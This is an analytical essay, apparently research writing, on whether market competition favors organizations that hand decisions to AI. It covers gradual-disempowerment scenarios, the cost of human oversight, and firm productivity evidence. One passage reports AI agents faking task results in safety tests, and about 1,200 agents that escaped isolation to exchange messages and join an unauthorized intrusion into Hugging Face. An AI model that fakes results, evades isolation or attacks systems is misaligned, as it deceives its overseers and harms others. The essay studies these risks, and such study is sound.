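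Krueger's objection comes closest to the selection argument. An organization that only takes advice from AI has to wait for people to make decisions. He thought that once software could simulate a meeting in seconds, spending hours or weeks on a real one would be organizational suicide. Leaders who turned down an effective arrangement because it would disempower people would struggle to keep their posts, and people who cared mostly about their immediate political survival would replace them.

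Krueger illustrated this with two teams, each made up of people and AI. The people in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people in team B ask for the same, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. Whichever team has more power at the end of the week survives. He predicted that team A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power.

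The prediction follows almost directly from the rules. A team that accepts an extra condition can at best match how well it would do without the condition. So Krueger needs the condition to hurt performance and a small deficit to be fatal, and his survival rule ensures the second. He also needs team A to exist. If every leader heeded the warning, nobody would give team A its instructions, unless a board or an electorate that didn't heed it had replaced one of those leaders. Krueger's case therefore depends on his claim that cautious leaders lose their posts, which is as much about the people who appoint leaders as about the leaders.

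Greenblatt asked why both teams couldn't survive, and whether team B would lose power once or go on losing it. He proposed a different contest, between two AI companies at the start of a period of very rapid progress. Company A only wants its AI systems to gain power, while company B wants its people to control as many resources as possible. B is equally likely to start at any point from three months behind A to three months ahead. If alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power just as A's does while still letting people decide how that power is eventually used, so B wins almost half the time.

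If alignment isn't solved, B spends an extra month on safety, which Greenblatt guessed might give it a 50% chance of success. B now wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which covers two months of the six-month range, or one chance in three. Combined with the 50% chance of success, B's overall chance is one in six, compared with one in two if caution had put it at no disadvantage.

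That threefold drop overstates the effect of competition in this model. The delay alone lowers B's chance of winning the race from a half to a third. The rest of the drop comes from the possibility that the safety work fails, and A, which does less of that work, is hardly safer. Greenblatt's numbers are guesses meant to show the structure of the problem, so the exact figure means little.

The main disagreement is about whether caution delays B once or with every new generation of AI. If B needs an extra month for each generation and A never does, B's chance of still being ahead is a third after one generation, a sixth after two and zero after three, even if all its safety work succeeds. Greenblatt thought a single delay would probably be enough, because AI systems that were well aligned, or close to it, would help align later ones.

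Krueger expected the choice between safety and performance to keep coming back, partly because checking that a system is safe would continue to take a lot of resources, even if the system was safe. He imagined people accepting an AI system's offer to build a successor that would win the competition but had only a 90% chance of being aligned. If they accepted seven such offers in a row, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 48%.

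Greenblatt's case leaves a lot of room for delegation, since he was content for AI to make an organization's decisions as long as people decided how to spend the profits. Another participant in the discussion compared a company that pays $5,000 a month for one person and $5,000 for five automated workers with a company that spends all $10,000 on ten automated workers. The participant thought investors would pick the second. Greenblatt granted that people might all lose their jobs quickly, but replied that some people could still keep control and feed everybody else cheaply, since food for the whole world costs around 1% of economic output.

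Greenblatt's company B hands nearly everything to AI but keeps the final decision, so it is also a delegating organization. Greenblatt and Krueger disagree about whether anyone still holds ultimate power once delegation has spread, but neither thinks cautious organizations are likely to stop the spread by setting an example. Others have moved toward Greenblatt's view on power. David Duvenaud, another author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that AI systems aligned to one person or organization would eventually start working on the problem themselves. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the few dozen people running the leading countries and AI companies could compete less hard once truthful AI assistants had warned them.

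### Copying a rival's strategy

Greenblatt's claim that B's AI can do whatever A's does is a version of an idea in Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Christiano supposed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain similar influence. He meant flexible influence, such as money or computing power, which is useful for many different goals.

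If the assumption holds, people who start with 99% of the resources can divide into 99 groups of 1% each and have every group do what the unaligned AI does with its 1%. On average, each group does as well as the AI, so people keep about 99%. In the replicator equation, this means the growth gap between people and the unaligned AI is zero.

Wei Dai, replying to Christiano, thought it was wrong to treat this as a default. He argued that people make mistakes and don't understand subtle strategies, and that an AI that defers to its user's wishes will inherit some of those mistakes, which an unaligned rival is free to exploit. Christiano answered that he had in mind broad requests, such as making money and keeping the user in control of it, and that the AI's judgment about which resources were worth having would reflect everything that unaligned AIs knew.

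Christiano did accept a different weakness. Even if somebody works out how to align AI, plenty of people may not bother, and whatever values result from what they do instead "will get a natural boost". He also worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. In both cases, people's behavior still varies after the warning, even if no leader who heeded it changes course.

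The strategy-stealing assumption doesn't help an organization that strictly heeds a warning against delegation. Its leaders can copy a rival's prices, hire away its engineers and lobby the same ministers, but if the rival grows because software makes its decisions in seconds, they have ruled out copying the source of that growth. An owner who delegates but keeps the last word can use the assumption to argue that he won't fall behind, while the cautious organization has to hope that its rivals gain little from delegating.

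## Whether organizations that delegate to AI perform better

Cautious organizations lose ground only if delegating to AI makes their rivals grow faster. Most of the extensive research on AI in business isn't about delegation, and studies often lump together using AI, replacing workers with it and letting it make decisions.

An insurer might give its claims staff software that summarizes medical reports and change nothing else. It might automate filing and dismiss half its clerks while adjusters still approve every payment. Or it might keep all its staff but let the software pay any claim under $5,000 without human approval. Only the third change delegates decisions to AI. A cautious rival can make the first two as well, so if they raise profits, that is no reason to expect competition to favor less cautious insurers.

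### When people could overrule the machine

Early studies mostly looked at people who got an algorithm's advice and were free to ignore it. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), the economists Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw the test's recommendation and could hire against it. With the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer, and managers who often overruled it hired people who left sooner. These firms might have done better by giving managers less freedom.

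*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The losses came mainly in making decisions, while teams tended to gain when they created content. The AI in these experiments is now old. As AI overtakes people at more kinds of decision, more firms will probably find that a human check makes their results worse, which is a good reason to expect delegation to improve performance.

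Delegating to AI can hurt performance partly because people stop paying attention. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes an experiment in which Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI of varying quality. The recruiters had to judge applicants' math skills, which were not obvious from the résumés, according to Collins in *Human-AI collaboration*. Recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with the weaker AI. They spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and didn't improve, while recruiters with the weaker AI stayed alert.

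A firm could respond by removing the recruiters or by giving them real authority over hiring, as the economist Susan Athey suggests in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*. People who have the authority to decide tend to put more work into deciding well, so a firm may gain by leaving them in charge even if the AI would make the better decision. The recruiters' results are therefore evidence against having a person approve a good AI's recommendations with little scrutiny, but they are less useful for choosing between full delegation and real human authority.

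How much a person adds also depends on what that person knows that the AI doesn't. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model someone who has private information, receives an AI recommendation and may combine the two badly. A loan officer who reads the same credit report as the AI and treats their agreement as two separate opinions becomes more confident without gaining any new information.

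Knowing where an AI system goes wrong is particularly valuable. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* compares a user to somebody crossing a bridge with spans of two meters and eight meters. The average span is five meters, but 80% of the distance is on the long ones, so the average span under the walker's feet is 6.8 meters. Similarly, a benchmark average can hide the weaknesses that users run into. If the walker can see the pylons, they can use the short spans and go around the long ones. A firm that delegates everything to an uneven AI system may therefore do worse than a cautious one that has learned when to trust it. This learning is slow, partly because people judge AI by the features of a task that matter for human performance, as *Human Learning about AI* (2024) proposes. A manager might trust software with a job merely because a person would find it easy.

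Fewer trials have tested AI acting alone. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. The AI conducted its interviews without help, but human recruiters made every hiring decision. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still employed after 30 days. An employer that insists on human hiring decisions could copy the whole arrangement, so the trial is better evidence for automating a step than for delegating a decision.

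### The price of attention

As a firm's AI improves, the firm has to pay people more to keep checking it, because reviewers have little reason to look for mistakes in work that is almost always right. Those mistakes may be rare but expensive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School worked this out in 2025 and call it the human-AI contracting paradox. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains it for managers.

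Suppose a reviewer earns a fee for every invoice that turns out correct, and checking one takes 50 cents' worth of effort. If the AI gets one invoice in ten wrong, checking raises the reviewer's chance of earning the fee by ten percentage points, so the fee has to be at least $5 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI gets one in a thousand wrong, the fee has to be at least $500. The firm pays it on every correct invoice, although nearly all of them would have been correct without checking.

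| AI error rate | Fee needed to keep the reviewer checking | Cost of a mistake above which checking is worth the effort | Cost of a mistake above which the firm will pay the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $5 | $50 |
| 1% | $50 | $50 | $5,000 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $500 | $500,000 |

If 1% of invoices contain a mistake and each mistake costs $1,000, checking an invoice saves $10 on average and takes 50 cents of effort, so the check is worth doing. But the firm would have to pay the reviewer $50 per check, so it does better to send the invoices out unchecked. This example assumes that a check catches every error and that the firm can't fine the reviewer.

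The firm could also keep using people for the work, or pick a less reliable AI system that keeps its reviewers attentive, and Bastani and Cachon expect some leaders to make one of these choices. Their result therefore gives firms a reason either to delegate fully or to use less AI, depending on how good the AI is compared with their people.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any payment rule based only on the accuracy of the finished work, the minimum cost of paying a reviewer rises as the AI's error rate, p, falls. If pay rises in a straight line with accuracy, the cost grows at least in proportion to 1/p. With more elaborate rules, such as a bonus for a nearly perfect month, the minimum cost grows with the logarithm of 1/p for a reviewer who doesn't mind risk. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, 1/p rises a hundredfold, but its logarithm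 only doubles. Actual costs may be higher than these minimums.

Yin and colleagues also suggest planting errors as a remedy. Suppose the firm puts a deliberate mistake in one invoice out of fifty and pays the reviewer $25 for each one caught. Checking then earns the reviewer an average of 50 cents an invoice however reliable the AI becomes, and the firm's cost stays at about 50 cents an invoice. The firm needs to know the right answers to the planted cases, and the planted errors have to look like real ones. That is feasible for invoices but would be harder for decisions whose quality nobody can judge for years, such as which drug to develop.

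Planting errors keeps oversight from getting more expensive, but the firm still pays for it on every item, and a delegating rival doesn't. This recurring cost slows a cautious firm's growth each year, though at 50 cents an invoice it may be too small to matter. Checking also takes time. In experiments in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses meant to encourage checking improved the results of people working with AI, but participants finished fewer tasks. The bonuses could also lead people to rely less on AI that was clearly better than they were.

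Workers can also lower quality by choosing to delegate. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives an example in which a worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI gets 65% right. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so he loses 1.4 units on average by passing a task to the AI unchecked. If doing the task himself takes more than 1.4 units of effort, he hands it over. His employer gains 14 from a success and loses 12 from a failure, so it loses 2.6 units on average when he delegates and recovers at most 1.5 from the effort he saves. The worker has judged his own interests correctly, but the organization does worse than it did without AI.

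In this model, workers who are good at spotting the AI's errors delegate, check the result and can be more valuable to their employer than before. For workers near the threshold, a small difference in checking skill determines whether they check at all. Two firms with the same AI could therefore get opposite results, depending on whom they employ.

Checking skill may not last. *The Institutional Window* (2026), a paper on keeping people able to take over from AI, sets out a model in which people learn from cases where the AI fails and lose skill when they aren't involved. The smallest share of cases that people must work on to keep their skill constant is

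$$h_{\min} = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi + \gamma}$$

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. If φ and γ are equal, people have to work on 67% of cases when the AI fails half the time, 91% when it fails one time in ten and 99% when it fails one time in a hundred. The paper estimates that radiologists would have to read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from the machine. Checking correct answers might teach them something too, but unless it taught as much as diagnosing a failure, the required share would still rise as the AI improved. A hospital that wants its doctors to be able to take over would have to give up most of the time that good AI could save.

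### What whole firms report

Company surveys mostly find small effects so far. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives reported that it had not changed sales per employee over the past three years. On average, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

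With numbers like these, selection would be very slow. If the whole 0.8% of extra output were an advantage over firms without AI, the growth gap would be about 0.0027 a year, and firms with 1% of the economy would need roughly 1,700 years to reach half. The executives may be too pessimistic, though, and they were thinking of AI as their firms used it at the time, mostly to generate text.

Other surveys are more favorable. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found gains in labor productivity, which were largest in finance and high-skill services. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, argues that results disagree partly because data sets measure different things, such as whether firms invent AI, buy it or try to impress investors with it.

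Even the share of firms that use AI depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study based on US Census Bureau data, puts it at 18%, or 32% if large employers are given more weight. It also finds that 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares several surveys and notes that about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work. The surveys differ in method, but the higher figure for individuals would make sense if some staff use AI that their employers don't count.

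None of these figures separates firms that let AI make decisions from firms that use it to draft emails. The average effect could be large even if all of it came from assistance, or small even if a few firms that delegate are doing very well.

The best estimate of a lasting effect on growth comes from *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026). It concludes that AI investment raises productivity growth by building up organization capital, the knowledge a firm gains from its own work that makes it more efficient. *Fact of the Week* (Long, 2026) puts the effect at roughly one additional percentage point of productivity growth a year among firms that invested more. If all of this became faster sales growth, such firms would take about 460 years to grow from 1% of the economy to half. However, the gains come from jobs that require AI skills, so they depend on people as well as software.

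Better firms may also adopt AI first. Yotzov and colleagues find that larger, more productive and better-paying firms are more likely to use AI, and that older firms are less likely to. A plain comparison of users with non-users would therefore count advantages that users already had as effects of AI. Surveys can also miss adopters that went out of business, which makes the remaining adopters look more successful, just as Borel's last few coin-tossing pairs look skillful because the others have dropped out. Firms that reorganize around AI may lose money while their staff learn new routines, and some will fail before they see the gains.

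Managers' reasons for adopting AI are a poor guide to its effects. According to TechInformed, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that early adopters' reasons for using AI didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries. This is consistent with Alchian's argument that markets select firms by their results, whatever their reasons for acting. Records may be more reliable than managers' opinions. Yotzov and colleagues cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment, for workers or workplaces, as of 2024.

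### A trial among startups

An experiment can keep better firms from selecting themselves by deciding at random which firms get help. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning did this with 515 high-growth startups in 2026. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all the firms got access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also got case studies of companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

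The startups that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the comparison group and completed 12% more tasks. They were 18% more likely to win paying customers and had 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5% less outside capital but about the same amount of labor. Compared with a survey, this is much stronger evidence that something about organizing around AI makes firms perform better.

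The researchers varied what founders knew about organizing work, not how many decisions they gave to AI. Some successful firms did delegate. One built a system that classified bids, checked them for compliance and set prices, and went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week program. Another replaced its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and collections staff with a chain of AI modules. But a founder who used AI to test more product ideas, and chose among them herself, would also count as a success. The trial did not measure how much revenue a firm would have lost by taking the same advice and keeping a person on every decision.

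The gain in revenue came mostly from the top tenth of firms, which matters for selection because large firms count for more in an industry's average. If 90 startups gain nothing and ten grow very large, the practices of those ten become common, even though a typical founder who copied them would have gained nothing.

How fast firms organized around AI would become common depends on whether the gain repeats. If organizing around AI multiplies a firm's revenue by 1.9 once, and growth rates are equal afterward, firms that do it and start with 1% of a market end up with about 1.9%. If they gained the same factor over their rivals every year, they would hold half the market in about seven years. A ten-week program is too short to show which case holds. Startups with few customers can double their revenue more easily than an established bank can, so a growth gap estimated from them is probably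 too high for most of the economy.

### Faster research at an AI laboratory

AI laboratories are probably the organizations that have changed the most. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could speed up other developers, so outsiders can't reproduce the estimate.

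An AI system that writes and runs the code for an experiment speeds up research whether a person or another AI system chose the experiment. METR's estimate does not separate these cases. A laboratory where people choose every experiment could get most of the same speedup, so the estimate is clearer evidence that AI assistance helps than that delegating judgment to AI does.

However, AI assistance can make delegation more valuable later. Suppose researchers take a week to choose an experiment and a month to run it, so each round takes about 37 days. Letting AI choose would save at most a fifth of that. If AI then cuts the running time to one day, each round takes eight days, seven of them spent choosing. A laboratory that let AI choose in an hour would now finish nearly eight rounds while a rival that left the choice to people finished one. It might still be ahead even if its choices were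 much worse. This arithmetic supports Krueger's point about meetings, but it assumes that better advice can't help people choose well any faster.

### Cheating, failed teamwork and lock-in

Delegating to AI can also hurt an organization. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, sometimes cheat, for example by faking a result. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), published by the security company Gray Swan, reports tests across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

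A purchasing department that ran a hundred such tasks on the most honest of these systems would have a 55% chance of at least one case of cheating. Systems may cheat less in ordinary office work than in a safety test. Still, the choice of supplier seems to matter a lot, so delegating firms may differ more from one another than from cautious firms. Firms that pick a cheating system and don't notice may do well for a while, because a faked result looks like a good one in the monthly totals.

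Teams of AI agents have had trouble working together. *Organizing Intelligence* cites tests from 2025 in which such teams failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because agents' actions conflicted, information was lost in handoffs or agents didn't check one another properly. In other tests, adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. Newer systems are much better, but coordination remains a weakness. The paper reports that in security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. Hundreds of them then took part in an unauthorized intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, instead of doing their assigned tasks.

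Delegating to AI may hurt performance in ways that don't look like failures. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models an industry in which every firm lets an AI agent choose its business model. Each agent predicts the results of many options, picks one and learns from what happens, but it never sees what the options it rejected would have earned. Eventually it predicts the results of its own choices almost perfectly and stops trying new ones. For example, a restaurant chain's agent might try home delivery in a bad month, conclude that it loses money and never try it again, while its forecasts for the dining room improve every year.

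Profits in such an industry can stay high. A manager could restart the search by adding a business model that the agent had never considered, but she has little reason to if profits are good. A cautious firm with an original idea could then take customers from all its automated rivals. A short trial would miss this possible advantage of human judgment. The argument rests on a model, though, and the model's builders know of no AI system that handles a firm's strategy from start to finish. Managers also get stuck in profitable habits without AI.

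### How a team of people can beat a better machine

Tests of individuals are a poor guide to which organizations will win, because firms compete as groups. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind distinguish competence, which is how well workers do their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together. Greater competence raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Coordination determines how large a firm can get before meetings and misunderstandings outweigh the gains from dividing up the work.

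Their example is a firm that needs both coding and writing. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. The firm's competence L is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which stays low if either one is low. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team that is half coders and half writers averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5, although no member has become any better. Output per worker in a firm of m workers is

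$$\frac{F}{m} = L \times e^{\phi m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{\bar{y}_*-1}$$

Output per worker is highest at a size of φ/(1 − ȳ*) − 1, where ȳ* is the workers' average coordination and φ, set at 1.75, measures the gain from dividing up work.

| Firm | Competence | Coordination | Best size | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders only | 1.8 | 0.75 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Copies of an AI that scores 4 at both tasks | 4 | 0.75 | 6 | 11.0 |
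| Equal numbers of coders and writers | 5 | 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 |
| The same AI with better coordination | 4 | 0.90 | 16.5 | 15.6 |

The AI in the second row is more than twice as competent as any single person, but a mixed team of people produces 25% more per worker than its copies do. Copies of one model all have the same strengths and weaknesses, so adding more of them doesn't make up for a weakness, while a firm can combine people with different skills. In the last row the AI is no better at coding or writing than in the second, yet it overtakes the human team because more copies can work together without getting in one another's way.

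Survival also depends on cost. If a copy costs as much to run as a person earns, the mixed human team beats the AI with a coordination of 0.75 but loses to the one with 0.90. If a person earns 1.5 times what a copy costs to run, the team loses to both.

Imas, Koh and Legg also give numerical examples of gradual and sudden displacement. In a firm that mixes AI with human specialists, the number of specialists needed falls smoothly from about four and a half to none as the AI's score at both tasks rises from 3 to about 3.3. Where people and AI work in separate firms and only the AI's coordination improves, all twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85. AI firms then become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once because they won't work for less than they could earn elsewhere.

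Which of these happens depends on whether combining people and AI improves a firm's performance. If they are strong at different tasks, a firm that uses both outperforms firms that use only one, and it can change the proportions gradually. If adding people to an AI firm mainly slows it down, mixed firms can't keep up, which leaves all-human firms competing against all-AI firms.

The sudden case is more dangerous for a cautious organization, because it cannot see the change coming in its past results. A law firm run entirely by people could match its automated rivals for ten years, conclude that caution does no harm, and then find that a small improvement in how AI agents share work has made it the expensive option. The growth gap would be near zero or negative for years and then large, so an estimate from the early years would be far too low. Firms that mix people and AI would see the change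 coming in their accounts.

Imas, Koh and Legg present these as scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not as forecasts. Their model covers who does the work but has no separate role for whoever approves it. A firm could run on thousands of AI copies and still have a person sign off on each contract, but that step would add to its costs, as a badly coordinated worker does. The added cost would hardly matter at one contract a week, but at one a second the firm would have to employ a large number of people to sign contracts or stop requiring signatures.

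## How strongly markets reward the better performer

A company that pays people to sign every contract shrinks only if somebody reacts to its higher costs. Customers may leave, a bank may refuse a loan, a competitor may buy the company, or the directors may dismiss the chief executive. They watch different signals, and some can take decades to act.

### Who does the selecting

Customers respond to price, quality and waiting time, and usually don't know how a company makes its decisions. A driver comparing car insurers can see the premium, but not whether a person approves the claims. Customers therefore reward delegation only if it makes the product cheaper or better, and they do so faster when switching is easy. Shoppers can switch supermarkets in a week, while a hospital may keep the same records system for fifteen years because moving the records is so difficult. If a delegating company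 cuts its costs but keeps its prices the same, its cautious rivals lose nothing until it spends the extra profit on growing.

Creditors can close a company that stops paying its bills, but they hardly care how large its profits are as long as it has some. If most insurers earn 8% on their capital and a cautious one earns 4%, the cautious one can stay in business indefinitely, especially if a family owns it. However, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, report that low productivity helps predict which factories close, even among factories of similar size and age. New factories replace them gradually. In American manufacturing, factories opened in the past year have about 1% of the jobs, and those opened in the past ten years have 26%.

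Investors and lenders rely partly on forecasts, so they can act before customers do. Without their money, a company cannot grow faster than it earns. If a delegating firm earns 10% on its capital and a cautious one earns 6%, and both reinvest everything, their growth rates differ by about 4 percentage points a year, and delegating firms would need about 115 years to go from 1% of the market to half. With outside money, a startup can multiply its capital in a single year. But investors may also back companies that merely talk about AI, and then firms that delegate badly grow too.

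Henry Manne argued in *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (1965) that a badly run company has a low share price, which attracts buyers who expect to run it better. Maksimovic and Phillips found in *The Market for Corporate Assets* (2001) that close to 7% of American manufacturing plants changed owners each year at the peak of an economic expansion. A takeover can very quickly turn a cautious company into one that delegates to AI, even if its old chief executive never changed his mind. Buyers can't take over a family firm that refuses to sell, or a public hospital.

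Kaplan and Minton (2012), in *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?*, found that about 16% of large American companies changed chief executive each year between 1992 and 2007, counting changes that followed takeovers and bankruptcies. Performance influences boards' decisions to replace chief executives, but boards judge it poorly. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, studied 3,365 changes and found that boards were more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the whole industry was doing badly. A fall in the industry's performance from the 90th percentile to the 10th doubled the chance of dismissal. A cautious leader could therefore lose her job in an industry slump that had nothing to do with her caution. For the same reason, if a company says it replaced its chief executive over AI strategy, that is only weak evidence that caution had hurt the company.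 The board may have wanted someone to blame, or a good story for investors.

Takeovers and new chief executives can spread delegation even where delegating firms grow no faster than others. If 16% of companies change leader each year, and one new leader in five starts delegating and never goes back, then about 3% of cautious companies switch each year. Half would have switched after about 22 years. If only one in a hundred delegated, reaching that point would take more than four centuries.

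### Splitting up productivity growth

Economists have measured how much of an industry's improvement comes from firms that change and how much comes from some firms replacing others. They have done this mostly for productivity, the output that a firm gets from its inputs. The method Foster and colleagues prefer splits the change in an industry's average productivity, P, into five sums:

$$\Delta P = \sum_{C} s_0\,\Delta p + \sum_{C} (p_0-P_0)\,\Delta s + \sum_{C}\Delta p\,\Delta s + \sum_{N} s_1(p_1-P_0) - \sum_{X} s_0(p_0-P_0)$$

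Here p is a plant's productivity and s its share of the industry. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the start and end of the period. C stands for plants that operate throughout, N for new plants and X for plants that close.

Suppose an industry starts with four textile mills of equal size.

| Mill | Share at start | Productivity at start | Share after ten years | Productivity after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
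| A | 25% | 100 | 30% | 110 |
| B | 25% | 100 | 15% | 100 |
| C | 25% | 120 | 30% | 120 |
| D | 25% | 80 | closed | closed |
| E | not yet open | not yet open | 25% | 130 |

Average productivity rises from 100 to 116.5. Mill A's improvement, measured at its original size, adds 2.5 points (the within-plant part). The growth of mill C, which was already better than average, adds 1 point (the between-plant part). Mill A also grew while it improved, which adds 0.5 (the "cross" part). The arrival of mill E adds 7.5 points and the closure of mill D adds 5, so entry and exit account for about three quarters of the rise.

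The split resembles the one in the Price equation. If every existing leader refused to delegate, the within and cross parts of any rise in delegation would be zero, so the rise could come only from entry, exit and shifts between firms.

Foster and colleagues estimate that US manufacturing productivity rose by about 10% between 1977 and 1987. They attribute 48% of the rise to changes within plants, 26% to entry and exit, and 34% to a cross term, which is positive when plants' productivity and share tend to move in the same direction. Shifts between plants contributed −8%, because plants that were more productive at the start tended to lose share.

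These figures depend on the method. If a plant mistakenly overstates its output in one year, it will seem to have become larger and more productive at once, which inflates the cross part. A second method reduces this problem by averaging each plant's size and productivity over the start and end of the period. It gives 65% for change within plants, 10% for shifts between them and 25% for entry and exit. The entry and exit share is nearly the same under both methods, so it is the most trustworthy of the three. It implies that replacing old plants with new ones raised productivity by about 2.6% over ten years.

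Plant replacement matters more in recessions. In the weak economy of 1987 to 1992, productivity rose by only 3.3%. Plants that closed had made 13% of output, and the new ones, which made 12% of it by the end, were about 7% more productive than those they replaced. If downturns speed up selection in general, competition might spread delegation in bursts rather than at the steady rate that the replicator equation assumes.

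### Steel and retail

American steel companies became more productive mostly by changing the plants they already had. The average steelworker's mill had 7,000 workers in 1980 and 4,000 by 1985, and many of the mills that shrank became much more productive. Foster and colleagues attribute 93% of the growth in steel output per hour between 1977 and 1987 to change within plants, although smaller "mini-mills" were also displacing older mills.

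Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006), in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, found that virtually all of the growth in retail labor productivity in the 1990s came from new stores replacing much less productive ones. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, report that the share of retail sales and employment held by companies with a single store fell from half to a third between 1977 and 2007, almost entirely because of large national chains. The chains were about 35% more productive, and they used information technology to run supply networks that a single shop could not have built, however willing its owner was.

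The retail figures give a rare estimate of a growth gap over decades. The odds in favor of multi-store companies rose from even to two to one in thirty years, which implies a gap of about 0.023 a year. A clear productivity advantage therefore took a generation to transform the industry.

If leaders strictly heeded a warning against delegation, their industries would probably behave more like retail than steel. An ordinary steel company could copy a competitor's better method, which kept the gap between them from growing too wide. A company that refused to delegate would not catch up this way even if delegation worked better, just as a corner shop could not become a national chain. Past estimates of selection come mainly from industries in which laggards were free to catch up, so they may understate how much replacement would follow if laggards refused to adopt the better method.

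### Better firms that don't grow much faster

In the United States, more than one job in ten disappears each year and more than one in ten is new. Only about a tenth of this movement is between industries. But jobs often don't move toward more productive firms.

Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, 2015) studied about 36,000 manufacturers in four countries in the years up to 2007. They measured how much of each industry's growth in output per worker came from shifts in employment between existing firms. In the median industry, the share was 10% in France, 9% in the United States, 6% in the United Kingdom and −1% in Germany. They expected selection to be stronger in the two more market-oriented economies, but it wasn't. Selection also wasn't consistently strong in the same industries across countries. In French textiles, shifts between firms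 accounted for 57% of the growth, while in the other three countries they reduced it.

Dosi and colleagues also tested directly whether more productive firms grow faster. Productivity explained 14% to 19% of the differences in sales growth in the median industry. A firm whose output per worker rose by 1% tended to sell about 0.2% more that year. The extra growth then stopped, because the previous year's productivity had a roughly equal effect in the opposite direction. A firm that becomes 10% more productive than its rivals and stays 10% ahead would therefore get a one-time sales gain of about 2%.

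In the replicator equation, a permanently better firm has a steady growth advantage, but in these data a firm has to keep pulling further ahead of its rivals to keep outgrowing them. Long reports an extra percentage point of productivity growth for firms that invest more heavily in AI. If only a fifth of that became extra sales, the growth gap would be 0.002, and those firms would take about 2,300 years to go from 1% of the economy to half, instead of 460.

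Dosi and colleagues suspect that the true link between productivity and growth is even weaker than 0.2, since good management, for example, would raise both. But their data leave out companies with fewer than 20 employees and can't distinguish a firm that closed from one that stopped filing accounts, so they miss the replacement of whole firms, the part of selection that mattered most in retail. Dosi and colleagues also found that selection was stronger among small and medium-sized firms.

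Better performers take over a market only if they want to expand. *Corporate performances and market selection* (Secchi 2010) found that efficient Italian and French manufacturers earned higher profits year after year but grew little or no faster than less efficient ones. Their owners presumably took the money out or didn't want a larger company. In an industry like that, firms that delegate to AI could be more profitable for decades while cautious firms kept their customers.

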